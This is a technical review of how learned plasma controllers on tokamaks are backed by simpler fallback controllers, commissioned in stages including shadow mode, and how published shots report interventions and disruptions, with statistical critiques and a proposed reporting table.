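The Simplex architecture is a general design for backing up a complex controller with a simple one. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe runs the system, and a monitor can switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008) traces the design to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, and applies it to systems with learned components.

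The safety argument depends on the simple controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The monitor must switch to the simple controller before the system leaves this set. A common rule leaves a safety margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step.

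With the 5 cm recovery limit from above, a plasma with a growth rate of 150 per second moves at up to 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 metres per second. For a delay of 1 millisecond, the margin is 7.5 millimetres, so the monitor should switch at about 4.2 cm. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, the speed reaches 70 metres per second and the margin is 7 cm. This exceeds the recoverable range, so the policy could never take command under this rule. The rule is too cautious here because it assumes the top speed throughout the delay. The exponential formula allows switching at 1.2 cm, but with a delay of 2 milliseconds even that formula gives the impractical 3 millimetres in the table.

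A tokamak fits the design imperfectly because its classical controllers are well tested but not verified in this sense. Vertical displacements caused most of EXL-50U's disruptions during a period when its PID loop was in control. The recoverable set also changes with the plasma's shape, current and pressure. For vertical motion, ITER's measure of the largest recoverable displacement, ΔZ_max, is an estimate of this set. A monitor could compare the plasma's displacement with a ΔZ_max updated during the shot, but the estimate would have to account for the fallback controller's real delays and voltage limits.

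Simplex designs also differ in what happens after the switch. In the traditional version, the simple controller keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to retrain the neural controller after a failure and return control to it. Its test cases include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a return once the system is safe and stable. The traditional version seems better for tokamaks for now, because most shots last only seconds. The classical controller can finish or end the shot, and engineers can find out what went wrong before the next one. Returning control during the shot would add another risky handover to gain only a few more seconds of learned control.

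### The closest published test

There seems to be no published tokamak shot in which an event triggered a return from a learned to a classical controller. The closest case is TCV shot 87970, in which Wang and colleagues used a small state machine to monitor how much magnetic flux the solenoid had left to drive the plasma current. When the remaining flux fell below a threshold, the state machine switched to new targets for an early ramp-down, with lower current and elongation. The neural network remained the controller and worked towards the new targets.

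TCV's protection system misclassified the ramp-down as a disruption and caused a real one. Wang and colleagues suggest either raising the protection system's thresholds to allow for fast, deliberate ramp-downs or coordinating planned changes with it in advance. A triggered fallback could cause the same error, but its timing can't be known in advance, so the monitor would have to notify the protection system at the moment it switches controllers. The protection system would still need to detect a real disruption if the fallback failed.

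## Shadow mode and staged commissioning

Engineers can find many of a learned controller's faults before it takes over a plasma. They can test it in stages, each closer to full control of a real shot:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Instability, poor tracking and broken limits on a simulated plasma | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Replay of recorded shots | Strange commands in response to real sensor data | How the plasma would respond |
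| Real control computer with a simulated plasma | Missed deadlines, swapped channels, faulty handovers | Errors in the plasma model and the real sensors |
| Shadow mode on live shots | Timing and data faults under real conditions | How the plasma would respond |
| Short window with limited authority | The real plasma's response near one operating point | Slow drifts and other phases of the shot |
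| Full command | The combined behaviour of controller, plasma and protection | Rare events |

In shadow mode, the controller reads live data and computes commands, but the software only records them while another controller runs the plasma.

### What shadow mode leaves untested

The main weakness of shadow mode is that the network's commands do not affect the plasma, so it does not test whether the plasma would be stable under the network's control. A simple model of vertical motion shows the problem. Let z be the plasma's displacement, γ its growth rate, u the coil voltage and b the strength with which that voltage moves the plasma:

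dz/dt = γz + bu.

If the network responds with u = −Kz and is in command, this becomes

dz/dt = (γ − bK)z,

which is stable only if bK is greater than γ. A shadow-mode log contains z and the network's u, so it gives K but not b. Suppose that γ is 150 per second and that bK is 200 per second in the simulator (invented figures). Displacements then shrink at 50 per second. If the real coils move the plasma 30% less than the simulated ones, bK is only 140, and displacements grow at 10 per second. The network's recorded response to a given displacement would be the same in both cases.

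The log also contains the classical controller's commands, which do move the plasma, so engineers could try to estimate b from them. But if the classical controller also responds in proportion to z, with a gain K_c, they can estimate only the combined rate γ − bK_c, which many pairs of γ and b would produce. Adding a small, known test voltage to the classical command would let them estimate γ and b separately, then calculate whether the network would be stable before giving it control.

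Differences between the two controllers' commands are also hard to interpret. Degrave and colleagues note that different coil voltages can produce the same plasma configuration on TCV, so a network's commands can differ from the classical controller's and still be correct. Shadow mode also exposes the network only to plasmas that the classical controller produces, not to those that the network's own commands might produce.

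For a disruption predictor, shadow mode is nearly a full test. The predictor receives the same signals whether or not its alarm triggers anything, and the shot then shows whether the plasma disrupts. FRNN ran in shadow mode on DIII-D, and DPRF apparently did too in most of its shots. Shadow mode also avoids a problem seen on JET, where mitigation ended many shots before anyone could tell whether an alarm was right.

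The number of disruptions matters more than the number of shots. To show with 95% confidence that a predictor detects at least 95% of disruptions, operators would need to see it catch 59 in a row. If 10% of shots disrupt, that takes about 590 shots.

Shadow mode leaves the path from the alarm to the actuator untested. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a way to test part of this path for a network that predicts bursts at the plasma's edge. Without waiting for a real event, operators can replace the network's prediction with a preset signal and check that the alarm reaches the controller and that the controller handles it correctly.

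### Running old and new controllers in parallel

Shadow mode also works well for a controller that copies an existing one. In *Architecture and Commissioning of the TCV Distributed Feedback Control System*, Paley, Coda and colleagues describe how TCV replaced its analogue control system with a digital one in 2010. They first ran the digital system in parallel, on the same input signals, to check its outputs. They then let it control an entire standard shot, which TCV runs at the start of each experimental day. Both systems used the same control law, so matching outputs meant that the new one would control the plasma in the same way, apart from differences in timing. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no existing controller to match, so its outputs can't be checked this way.

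The fullest published commissioning sequence for a neural network in magnetic control comes from MAST-U, where the network is only one part of a classical controller. MAST-U controls the plasma's shape with virtual circuits, combinations of coil-current changes that each move one feature of the plasma, such as the X-point, and leave the others roughly in place. Engineers normally compute these circuits before the shot for a few reference plasmas. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to update them every 5 to 5.6 milliseconds during the shot. They left the feedback controller, its gains and the machine protection unchanged.

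The team first compared the networks' circuits with ones computed from physics. Pentland (2026), in an earlier paper in the same series, then tested them in closed-loop simulations, where they coped with measurement errors and different update rates. Next came software tests, replays of recorded shots and shadow mode, which the team calls "piggyback" mode. The conventional controller ran the plasma while the new software recorded the coil currents it would have requested. Only then did the new circuits control real plasmas:

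| Shot | Shape parameters under the new circuits | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53996 | 3, held constant | Reached its planned duration |
| 54000 | 4, with deliberate changes | Followed the changes until a probe-protection trip at 563 ms |
| 54002 | 6, with a large change of shape | Completed the change, then lost shape control at about 380 ms |
| 54168 | All 7 | Reached the planned ramp-down at 1 s, with less smooth control |

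Amorisco and colleagues suspect that a bias in the real-time estimate of where the plasma's exhaust meets the wall, rather than the new circuits, caused the trip in shot 54000. They limited the exhaust's movement in shot 54002 to avoid another trip.

The loss of control in shot 54002 is more informative. It followed an interaction near the entrance to the divertor, the chamber that receives the exhaust. The simulation before the shot had not shown this interaction, and the controller was not regulating the exhaust's position at that point. Shadow mode could hardly have revealed the problem either, because the plasma reached this shape only under the new circuits.

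Earlier stages might have caught the difficulty in shot 54168. At about 0.5 seconds, two of the seven shape parameters responded to the coils in almost the same way, so small corrections turned into large current requests. For example, suppose one coil moves two features of the plasma by 1 cm each per kiloampere, and a second coil moves them by 1 and 1.1 cm. To move the first feature by 1 cm and leave the second in place, the controller needs +11 kA in the first coil and −10 kA in the second. If the second coil moved the features by 1 and 2 cm, +2 and −1 kA would be enough. Amorisco and colleagues think the similar responses may have contributed to the rougher control but have not established that they did.

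Software can calculate this amplification without controlling the plasma. In shot 53996, control was stable and corrections needed at most about 1 to 2 kA per centimetre. A limit based on that figure would be a useful test in replay or shadow mode if the plasmas in those shots resemble the planned one.

### Test sequences on TCV and DIII-D

Degrave and colleagues used fewer commissioning stages for their policies on TCV. After training in simulation, they used an automated benchmark to check that every compiled policy consistently met its time limit. They report no shadow-mode stage before the policies took full control of the coils.

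Before the shot with neutral beam heating, Degrave and colleagues ran a test shot on an easier, unheated plasma, using the same controller and targets. The controller performed similarly in the two shots until the heating began. They describe this as a simple repeatability test. It also reduced the number of new conditions in the heated shot, but it could not show how the controller would handle the extra pressure.

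On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues tested their policies at the end of other groups' shots. This timing protects the other groups' data, but not necessarily the machine, because a disruption late in the flat top can be as severe as an earlier one.

In shot 201382, the team extended the network's control from the 0.5 seconds of shot 201381 to 3 seconds, and also switched off the separate vertical loop 3 seconds into the shot. Although they made both changes at once, they could still compare the plasma with and without the loop.

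The same session included a test of one policy well outside its training conditions. The policy had trained on an L-mode plasma with only short bursts of 2 MW of beam heating, but in shot 201395 it controlled an H-mode plasma with a continuous 7.5 MW. The errors were larger than usual and disappeared after the beams switched off.

DIII-D can also connect its control system directly to a simulated plasma in GSevolve, the simulator Sorokin and colleagues used to compare their network with isoflux. Their policy trained at 1 kHz but ran at 4 kHz in GSevolve and on the machine, with no loss of performance. They present the GSevolve runs as a comparison of controllers, not as a condition for starting the experiment.

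Neither of their simulators reproduced the large X-point error in one of the DIII-D shots, but replay might have exposed the sensor offset that they suspect caused it. Their network has an extra output that estimates the shape error. On data from real shots, it agreed with the standard reconstruction to within 1.2 to 1.4 cm on average, but averaging over eight points could hide a large error at the X-point.

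Tests on a simulated plasma can also miss conflicts with the protection system if they leave that system out. On TCV, Wang and colleagues simulated their early ramp-down successfully, but the real protection system then misclassified it as a disruption. Feeding the simulated plasma current to the system's disruption detector could have revealed the conflict.

### When to move to the next stage

No laboratory seems to have published numerical criteria for moving a learned controller from one stage to the next. The timing benchmark on TCV comes closest, because a policy either meets the 50-microsecond limit or fails it. The TCV accuracy targets describe a good result, but Degrave and colleagues do not present them as conditions for the next shot. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) outlines a framework for EXL-50U that runs from simulation and training to real-time deployment and tests on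 plasmas, but it does not define criteria for passing each stage.

Success rates alone cannot determine when a controller is ready for the next stage. To show with 95% confidence that a controller causes disruptions in fewer than 1% of shots, a team would need about 300 shots without a disruption, far more than it can run before each change. It makes more sense for each stage to rule out particular faults.

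Before leaving simulation, a policy should meet its targets across the whole range of expected plasmas, preferably also in a simulator not used in training. In replay and shadow mode, the real-time code should give the same commands as the original network for the same inputs, and those inputs should lie within the training range. Engineers should test the fallback and estimate from data how strongly the coils move the plasma before giving the policy a short window of real control. The window can then grow if the plasma responds as predicted. Checking this requires recording the predictions beforehand, as in the TCV ramp-down experiments.

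A learned controller's authority can be limited by giving it fewer quantities to control, as on MAST-U, or a narrower range of commands. One DIII-D controller adjusts beam power to suppress waves driven by fast particles, and operators set the minimum and maximum power and how quickly it may change. Similar limits could be dangerous for a policy controlling an elongated plasma if they left it too little voltage to hold the plasma. A better way to limit that policy's authority is to leave the fast vertical loop under classical control.

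If the controller or its task changes, the controller should go back to an earlier stage of commissioning. Tracey and colleagues simulated giving a policy new targets without retraining it. Moving the target shape down by 2 cm raised the average error only from 0.67 to 0.78 cm, but moving it by 10 cm raised the error to 3.4 cm. A 2 cm shift might therefore need only a quick simulation, while a 10 cm shift needs retraining.

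Retraining produces a new controller even if the settings stay the same. Across five training runs for the snowflake plasma, Tracey and colleagues found an average shape error of 1.1 cm, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.5 cm. A successful test of one network is therefore weak evidence about another trained in the same way. On DIII-D, operators can load new weights for one type of network during an experiment, but the new network should at least go through replay before it commands anything.

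### Skipping stages on small machines

On a small machine, a disruption usually ruins only one shot, so it can be reasonable to go from simulation almost straight to full command. A stage is worth adding if c < q·L, where c is the time it takes, q is the chance that it catches a fault the other stages would miss, and L is the time that fault would lose. Suppose shadow mode takes two days to set up and has a 20% chance of catching such a fault. If the fault would ruin a 15-minute shot, shadow mode saves three minutes on average, but if it would cause a six-month repair, shadow mode saves more than a month. A real shot also tests the plasma's response, which shadow mode cannot do.

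This argument applies more to some stages than to others. Once the software exists, timing checks and replays take no machine time and can prevent failures that would be hard to diagnose afterwards. Shadow mode also needs much less dedicated machine time after the first controller, because it can run during other groups' shots. The argument is weakest for small machines with scarce experimental time, where even a harmless disruption uses up one of the few shots available.

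Skipping stages also loses information that operators of larger machines will need. ITER's operators cannot safely find out by trial and error how often a controller passes shadow mode and then fails in command. Operators of TCV or DIII-D could measure this by running every stage, recording the prediction from each one, and then letting the controller take over, including in some cases where shadow-mode results had raised doubts.

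## What published learned-control shots report about interventions

Few teams that control a plasma with a neural network count how often another layer intervenes. In the main experiments on TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U, researchers clearly describe interventions in only two shots, both of which ended in a disruption. Interventions are probably more common and less harmful than these two cases suggest, because researchers need to explain a disruption but have little reason to write about a limit that prevented a problem.

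### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is any action by a layer outside the learned controller that changes, limits or ends its command of the plasma. The kinds differ in how much command the network keeps:

| Intervention | What happens to the network's command | Reported case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped command | The network stays in charge, but the actuator receives a different value | Lower bound on beam power, DIII-D shot 193277 |
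| Change of scenario | The network stays in charge with new targets or tasks | Early ramp-down, TCV shot 87970 |
| Triggered fallback | Another controller takes over | None known |
| Interlock trip | A protection system switches equipment off | Disruption detector, TCV shot 87970 |
| Mitigation | Gas or pellets end the plasma | None in the TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U studies below |
| Operator's abort | A person ends the shot | None in the TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U studies below |

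A scheduled return to classical control is not an intervention. A classical loop that runs beneath the network throughout, like the fast vertical loop on DIII-D, is not one either, because it is part of the system under test, but readers need to know that it was on.

Limits built into the network's own output don't count as interventions either. For example, the EXL-50U policy by Xing and colleagues cannot request more than 180 V in either direction, so no outside layer has to clip its requests. The policy can still reach the end of its range and be unable to counter further drift, but a count of interventions would not include this.

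A disruption can happen with or without an intervention. TCV shot 77505 disrupted under a learned policy with no reported intervention. In TCV shot 65566, which had no learned controller, the supervisor changed the scenario and the plasma disrupted anyway. In shot 87970, the intervention caused the disruption.

Clipping is awkward to count. If a bound holds back a command for 300 milliseconds in a loop that runs a thousand times a second, that is 300 clipped commands but only one episode. Seo and colleagues report only that the k = 0.2 policy, the most cautious of the three they tested, frequently ran into its bound. It would be more useful to give the number of episodes and the accumulated shortfall,

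S = ∫ |u_requested − u_applied| dt.

If a policy commanded 0.5 MW less beam power than the minimum allowed for 0.3 seconds (invented figures), and the beams were held at that minimum, the plasma would receive 0.15 MJ more heat than the policy commanded.

### What each study reports

| Study | Shots | Time under learned control | Interventions | Disruptions | Active protective layers named? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
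| TCV 2022, Degrave and colleagues | At least 7 described, attempts not reported | 0.2 s with two plasmas, about 0.9 s in the basic demonstration | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| TCV follow-up, Tracey and colleagues | 4 | 1 s in two holding tasks, 0.58 s in shot 77505 | Not reported | 1 | No |
| TCV 2026, Wang and colleagues | 4, plus earlier tests without a count | Not reported as a total | 1 change of scenario and 1 trip, both in 87970 | 1 | Only the disruption detector |
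| DIII-D tearing avoidance, Seo and colleagues | 4 named, total not reported | Not reported | Repeated clipping in 193277 | 2 | Only limits on beam power, torque and q95 |
| DIII-D magnetic control, Subbotin and colleagues | At least 14 | 0.5 s and 3 s in the first two | Not reported | Not reported | Only the optional vertical loop |
| EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues | "More than ten" | 0.2 s in shot 20177 | Not reported | None inside the windows, not reported afterwards | No |
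| EAST, Adishchev and colleagues | None, simulation only | None | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| HL-3, Wu and colleagues | A series, total open | 0.4 s in shot 12781 | Limit on voltage steps, number of times it acted open | Open | Open |
| KSTAR, trajectory planning | Open | None, the policy ran before the shot | Does not apply | Open | Open |

"Open" marks a figure that this count does not settle. For TCV 2022 and the DIII-D tearing study, "not reported" covers the articles' main text and methods but not their extended data figures. The EAST row leaves out the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues on isoflux control under large disturbances.

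The six TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U studies describe at least 44 shots under learned control and four disruptions. These counts do not give a disruption rate, because Degrave et al. and Subbotin et al. do not state how many of their shots disrupted, and Xing et al. do not follow theirs to the end.

The researchers attribute only one of the four disruptions, in shot 77505, to the learned controller. Tracey and colleagues say the controller struggled to keep a consistent shape, with the plasma boundary switching between the two X-points. For the other three disruptions, the researchers cite causes outside the network: a power bound, a loss of plasma-current control, and a protection system that misclassified a deliberate ramp-down.

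Those explanations may all be right, but the network, the limits around it and the protection system have to work together, and two of the three failures came from how they interacted. Counting every disruption and listing the suspected cause separately is better than leaving out those that the network does not seem to have caused.

### The DIII-D tearing-mode session

The session in which Seo and colleagues tested their tearing-mode policy comes closest to a comparison of disruption rates with and without learned control. In the shots up to 193276, either the policy was not in use or a tearing mode appeared before the policy took over. All of these shots disrupted except 193266, the low-pressure reference. From 193277 on, the policy was in control, and two shots disrupted.

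Shot 193277 disrupted after the lower bound on beam power kept the policy from cutting the heating further. In shot 193282, the team tested robustness by adding a steady 1.8 MW of radio-frequency heating in the plasma's core, outside the policy's control. They did this because ITER will combine such heating with its beams, and the extra heat can change how stable the plasma is.

At 3.1 seconds, the control system lost control of the plasma current. The edge safety factor rose from 3 to 4, taking the plasma out of the ITER-like regime. Estimated tearability briefly exceeded the threshold at 3.2 seconds. The plasma disrupted before the planned end of the flat top because its current was too low.

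Seo and colleagues say that the loss of current control was unintended and not directly related to the policy. This is plausible because the policy does not command the current, but they do not identify the cause in the text. An indirect link is possible, since beams can drive some current and changing the plasma's shape alters its inductance.

They also present the shot as evidence that the policy is robust, because tearability came back down. This is less convincing, since the higher safety factor alone might have lowered tearability.

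Seo and colleagues also do not mention whether DIII-D's off-normal and fault response system was active or whether anything tried to ramp the plasma down after 3.1 seconds, so the system may have been off, or it may have acted and failed.

The text names four shots under the policy (193277, 193280, 193281 and 193282) but gives no total. An extended data figure plots the performance of each shot in the session, so the total may be found there. If every shot from 193277 to 193282 ran under the policy and no others did, there were six. Two disruptions in four shots would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true disruption rate of 7% to 93%, and two in six with a rate of 4% to 78%.

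The two groups of shots differed in more than the controller, which is probably a bigger problem for the comparison than chance. Suppose, using invented totals, that nine of ten earlier shots disrupted and two of six later ones did. If the policy made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur only about 4% of the time.

One difference is pressure. The only earlier shot to avoid disruption had a beta_N target of 1.7, while shot 193273, which disrupted, had a target of 2.3. The policy set the pressure during the shot. If it mostly stayed between those values, a classical controller with an intermediate target might also have avoided disruption.

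Seo and colleagues note that the average time-integrated beta_N rose once the policy was in use, but this measure increases with the plasma's duration as well as its pressure. A plasma held at a beta_N of 2.3 for 3.1 seconds scores about 7, while one held at 1.9 for 6 seconds scores about 11 despite its lower pressure.

The groups also differ because of how the shots were sorted. A shot that developed a tearing mode before the takeover went into the earlier group, so every shot in the later group had already survived the first part of the discharge. Medical statisticians call this immortal time bias. Suppose that the policy has no effect, that 40% of shots develop a tearing mode before the takeover, and that half of the rest develop one afterwards. Then 70% of shots without the policy develop a tearing mode, compared with 50% of shots that reach the takeover, so the policy appears to help.

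From shot 193277 on, every plasma lasted until the policy took over. The policy cannot have caused this, because it was not yet controlling the plasma. Either the team was lucky or something else had improved, such as how operators raised the plasma pressure. The condition of the wall also changes over a day of experiments. Alternating between the two controllers, or choosing one at random before each shot, would have spread such changes over both groups.

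Seo and colleagues argue that their results carry more weight than the number of shots suggests, because the policy made many decisions in each one. This is a fair point about how tearability responds to commands. It does not help much with disruptions, which happen at most once per shot. Decisions within a shot also share the same plasma, wall and equipment faults. A standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is

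n_eff = n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of shots, m is the number of decisions in each and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same shot. With four shots, 100 decisions in each and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 decisions are worth about eight independent ones.

### What small samples allow

Suppose a team runs n independent shots and no protective layer intervenes. If the true chance of an intervention is p per shot, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

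p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Shots without an intervention | True rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Subbotin and colleagues based their main accuracy statistics on eleven shots, and Xing and colleagues tested their policy in about as many. With so few shots, the true intervention rate could be almost one in four even if no layer had intervened in any of them.

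The real uncertainty is larger because the 11 shots on DIII-D are not fully independent. They shared a plasma current, a target shape and a pair of networks. They also provide little evidence about other shapes.

A paper that doesn't mention interventions is also weaker evidence than one that states there were none. If researchers mention only a share s of interventions, the chance that a shot passes without a mention is 1 − p·s, and the upper limit on p rises from p_max to p_max/s. If 11 shots have no reported intervention and researchers mention half of all interventions, the true rate could be as high as 48%. For clipped commands, s could be very low, since a limit may act for a few milliseconds without anyone noticing.

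The control windows were also too short for the absence of disruptions to show that the learned policy is safer than the controller it replaced. On EXL-50U, 38% of shots disrupted under classical control. If a shot lasts one second and the risk is constant throughout, the expected number of disruptions per second is −ln(0.62), or 0.48. Xing and colleagues scored their policy over 0.1 seconds in each of seven shots, or 0.7 seconds in all. At that rate, classical control would get through 0.7 seconds without a disruption about 72% of the time. It would get through even 11 windows of 0.2 seconds without one about 35% of the time.

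Short shots put only a loose limit on how often interventions might occur in long ones. If no intervention happens in a total time T, the rate could still be as high as about 3/T at 95% confidence. Eleven 3-second runs without an intervention would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.09 per second, or about 36 interventions in a 400-second burn on ITER. The tests so far cannot rule out a rate that high, although nobody expects it and rates on DIII-D would not carry over to ITER anyway.

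### Which shots, and which part of each shot

Published shots are not a random sample, because teams choose shots that illustrate a result and may never report experiments that failed for mundane reasons. Wang and colleagues are unusually open about their early failures. Their initial experiments on TCV produced radial instabilities that seemed connected to the model of currents in the vessel wall. The successful shots followed after they removed that model from the voltage calculation, but they never found the root cause. They do not say how many shots the instabilities affected.

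Unreported shots can greatly change the failure rate. If k of n reported shots failed and m shots went unreported, the true rate lies between k/(n + m) and (k + m)/(n + m). Wang and colleagues report one disruption in four shots with the new controller. If three more shots had gone unreported (an invented number), the rate would be between 14% and 57%.

Showing selected shots is reasonable in a first demonstration, which only has to establish that something is possible. Degrave and colleagues needed only one successful run to show that a network could hold two plasmas in the vessel at once, and Seo and colleagues call their own work a proof of concept. But selected shots are a poor basis for judging reliability, for example when deciding how much protection the next machine needs.

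Even within a shot, the choice of window affects the result:

| Study | Part of the run that researchers scored | What this leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracey and colleagues, shot 77505 | While the policy still controlled the plasma | The loss of control and the disruption |
| Subbotin and colleagues | Last 100 ms of each policy's run | The takeover |
| Xing and colleagues | First 100 ms of each takeover | Later deterioration and the return to classical control |

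Xing and colleagues chose their scoring window to compare the policy with the PID controller at nearly the same plasma current. That suits a comparison of accuracy but is a poor way to find control problems. In shot 20177, one of the seven they scored, the window ends at 650 milliseconds, just as the current begins to fall and control gets worse. If the average error were 3 millimetres in the first half of a run and 20 in the second (invented figures), scoring only the first half would give 3 millimetres instead of 11.5.

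Scoring the end of each run, as Subbotin and colleagues did, at least catches slow deterioration. The right window for counting interventions runs from when the policy takes over to the end of the shot, including any time after control returns to the classical system. A policy can hand back a plasma that is already in difficulty, and the disruption may follow a few milliseconds later.

### What a minimal report should contain

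A short table in a supplement would be enough to answer most of these questions. It should include:

- every shot in which the learned controller was loaded and enabled, including those that failed before it took over, and the rule for choosing which shots to discuss in detail
- the start and planned end of learned control in each shot, the actual end, and the reason for it
- the version of the network
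- which limits, supervisors, predictors, fallbacks and interlocks were active, which ran in shadow mode and which were off, with their thresholds
- the time, kind and duration of each intervention, with the requested and applied commands
- whether and when the plasma disrupted, the plasma current at that moment, and the suspected cause
- how the team chose the comparison shots and in what order it ran them.

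If no layer intervened, the table should give a zero. A blank could mean that nothing happened or that nobody checked.

Three of the four reported disruptions show how much of this is missing even for shots that researchers discuss at length:

| Item | TCV 77505 | TCV 87970 | DIII-D 193282 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned control began | 0.45 s | 0.175 s, with a 25 ms transition | Not in the text |
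| Planned end | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| First reported sign of trouble | Growing vertical oscillations, start time not in the text | Low-flux alarm, a planned trigger | Loss of current control at 3.1 s |
| Response by another layer | Not reported | New targets, then hardware disabled | Not reported |
| Time of disruption | 1.028 s | Not in the text | Not in the text |
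| Plasma current at disruption | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not in the text |

The plasma current matters because it largely determines the damage.

Most of this information should take little extra work to collect, since control systems already log measurements and commands. Clipped commands are the likely exception, because a log that stores only the voltage or power sent to the actuator omits the value the network requested. Engineers would have to record both values, and a short program could then find every interval in which they differed.
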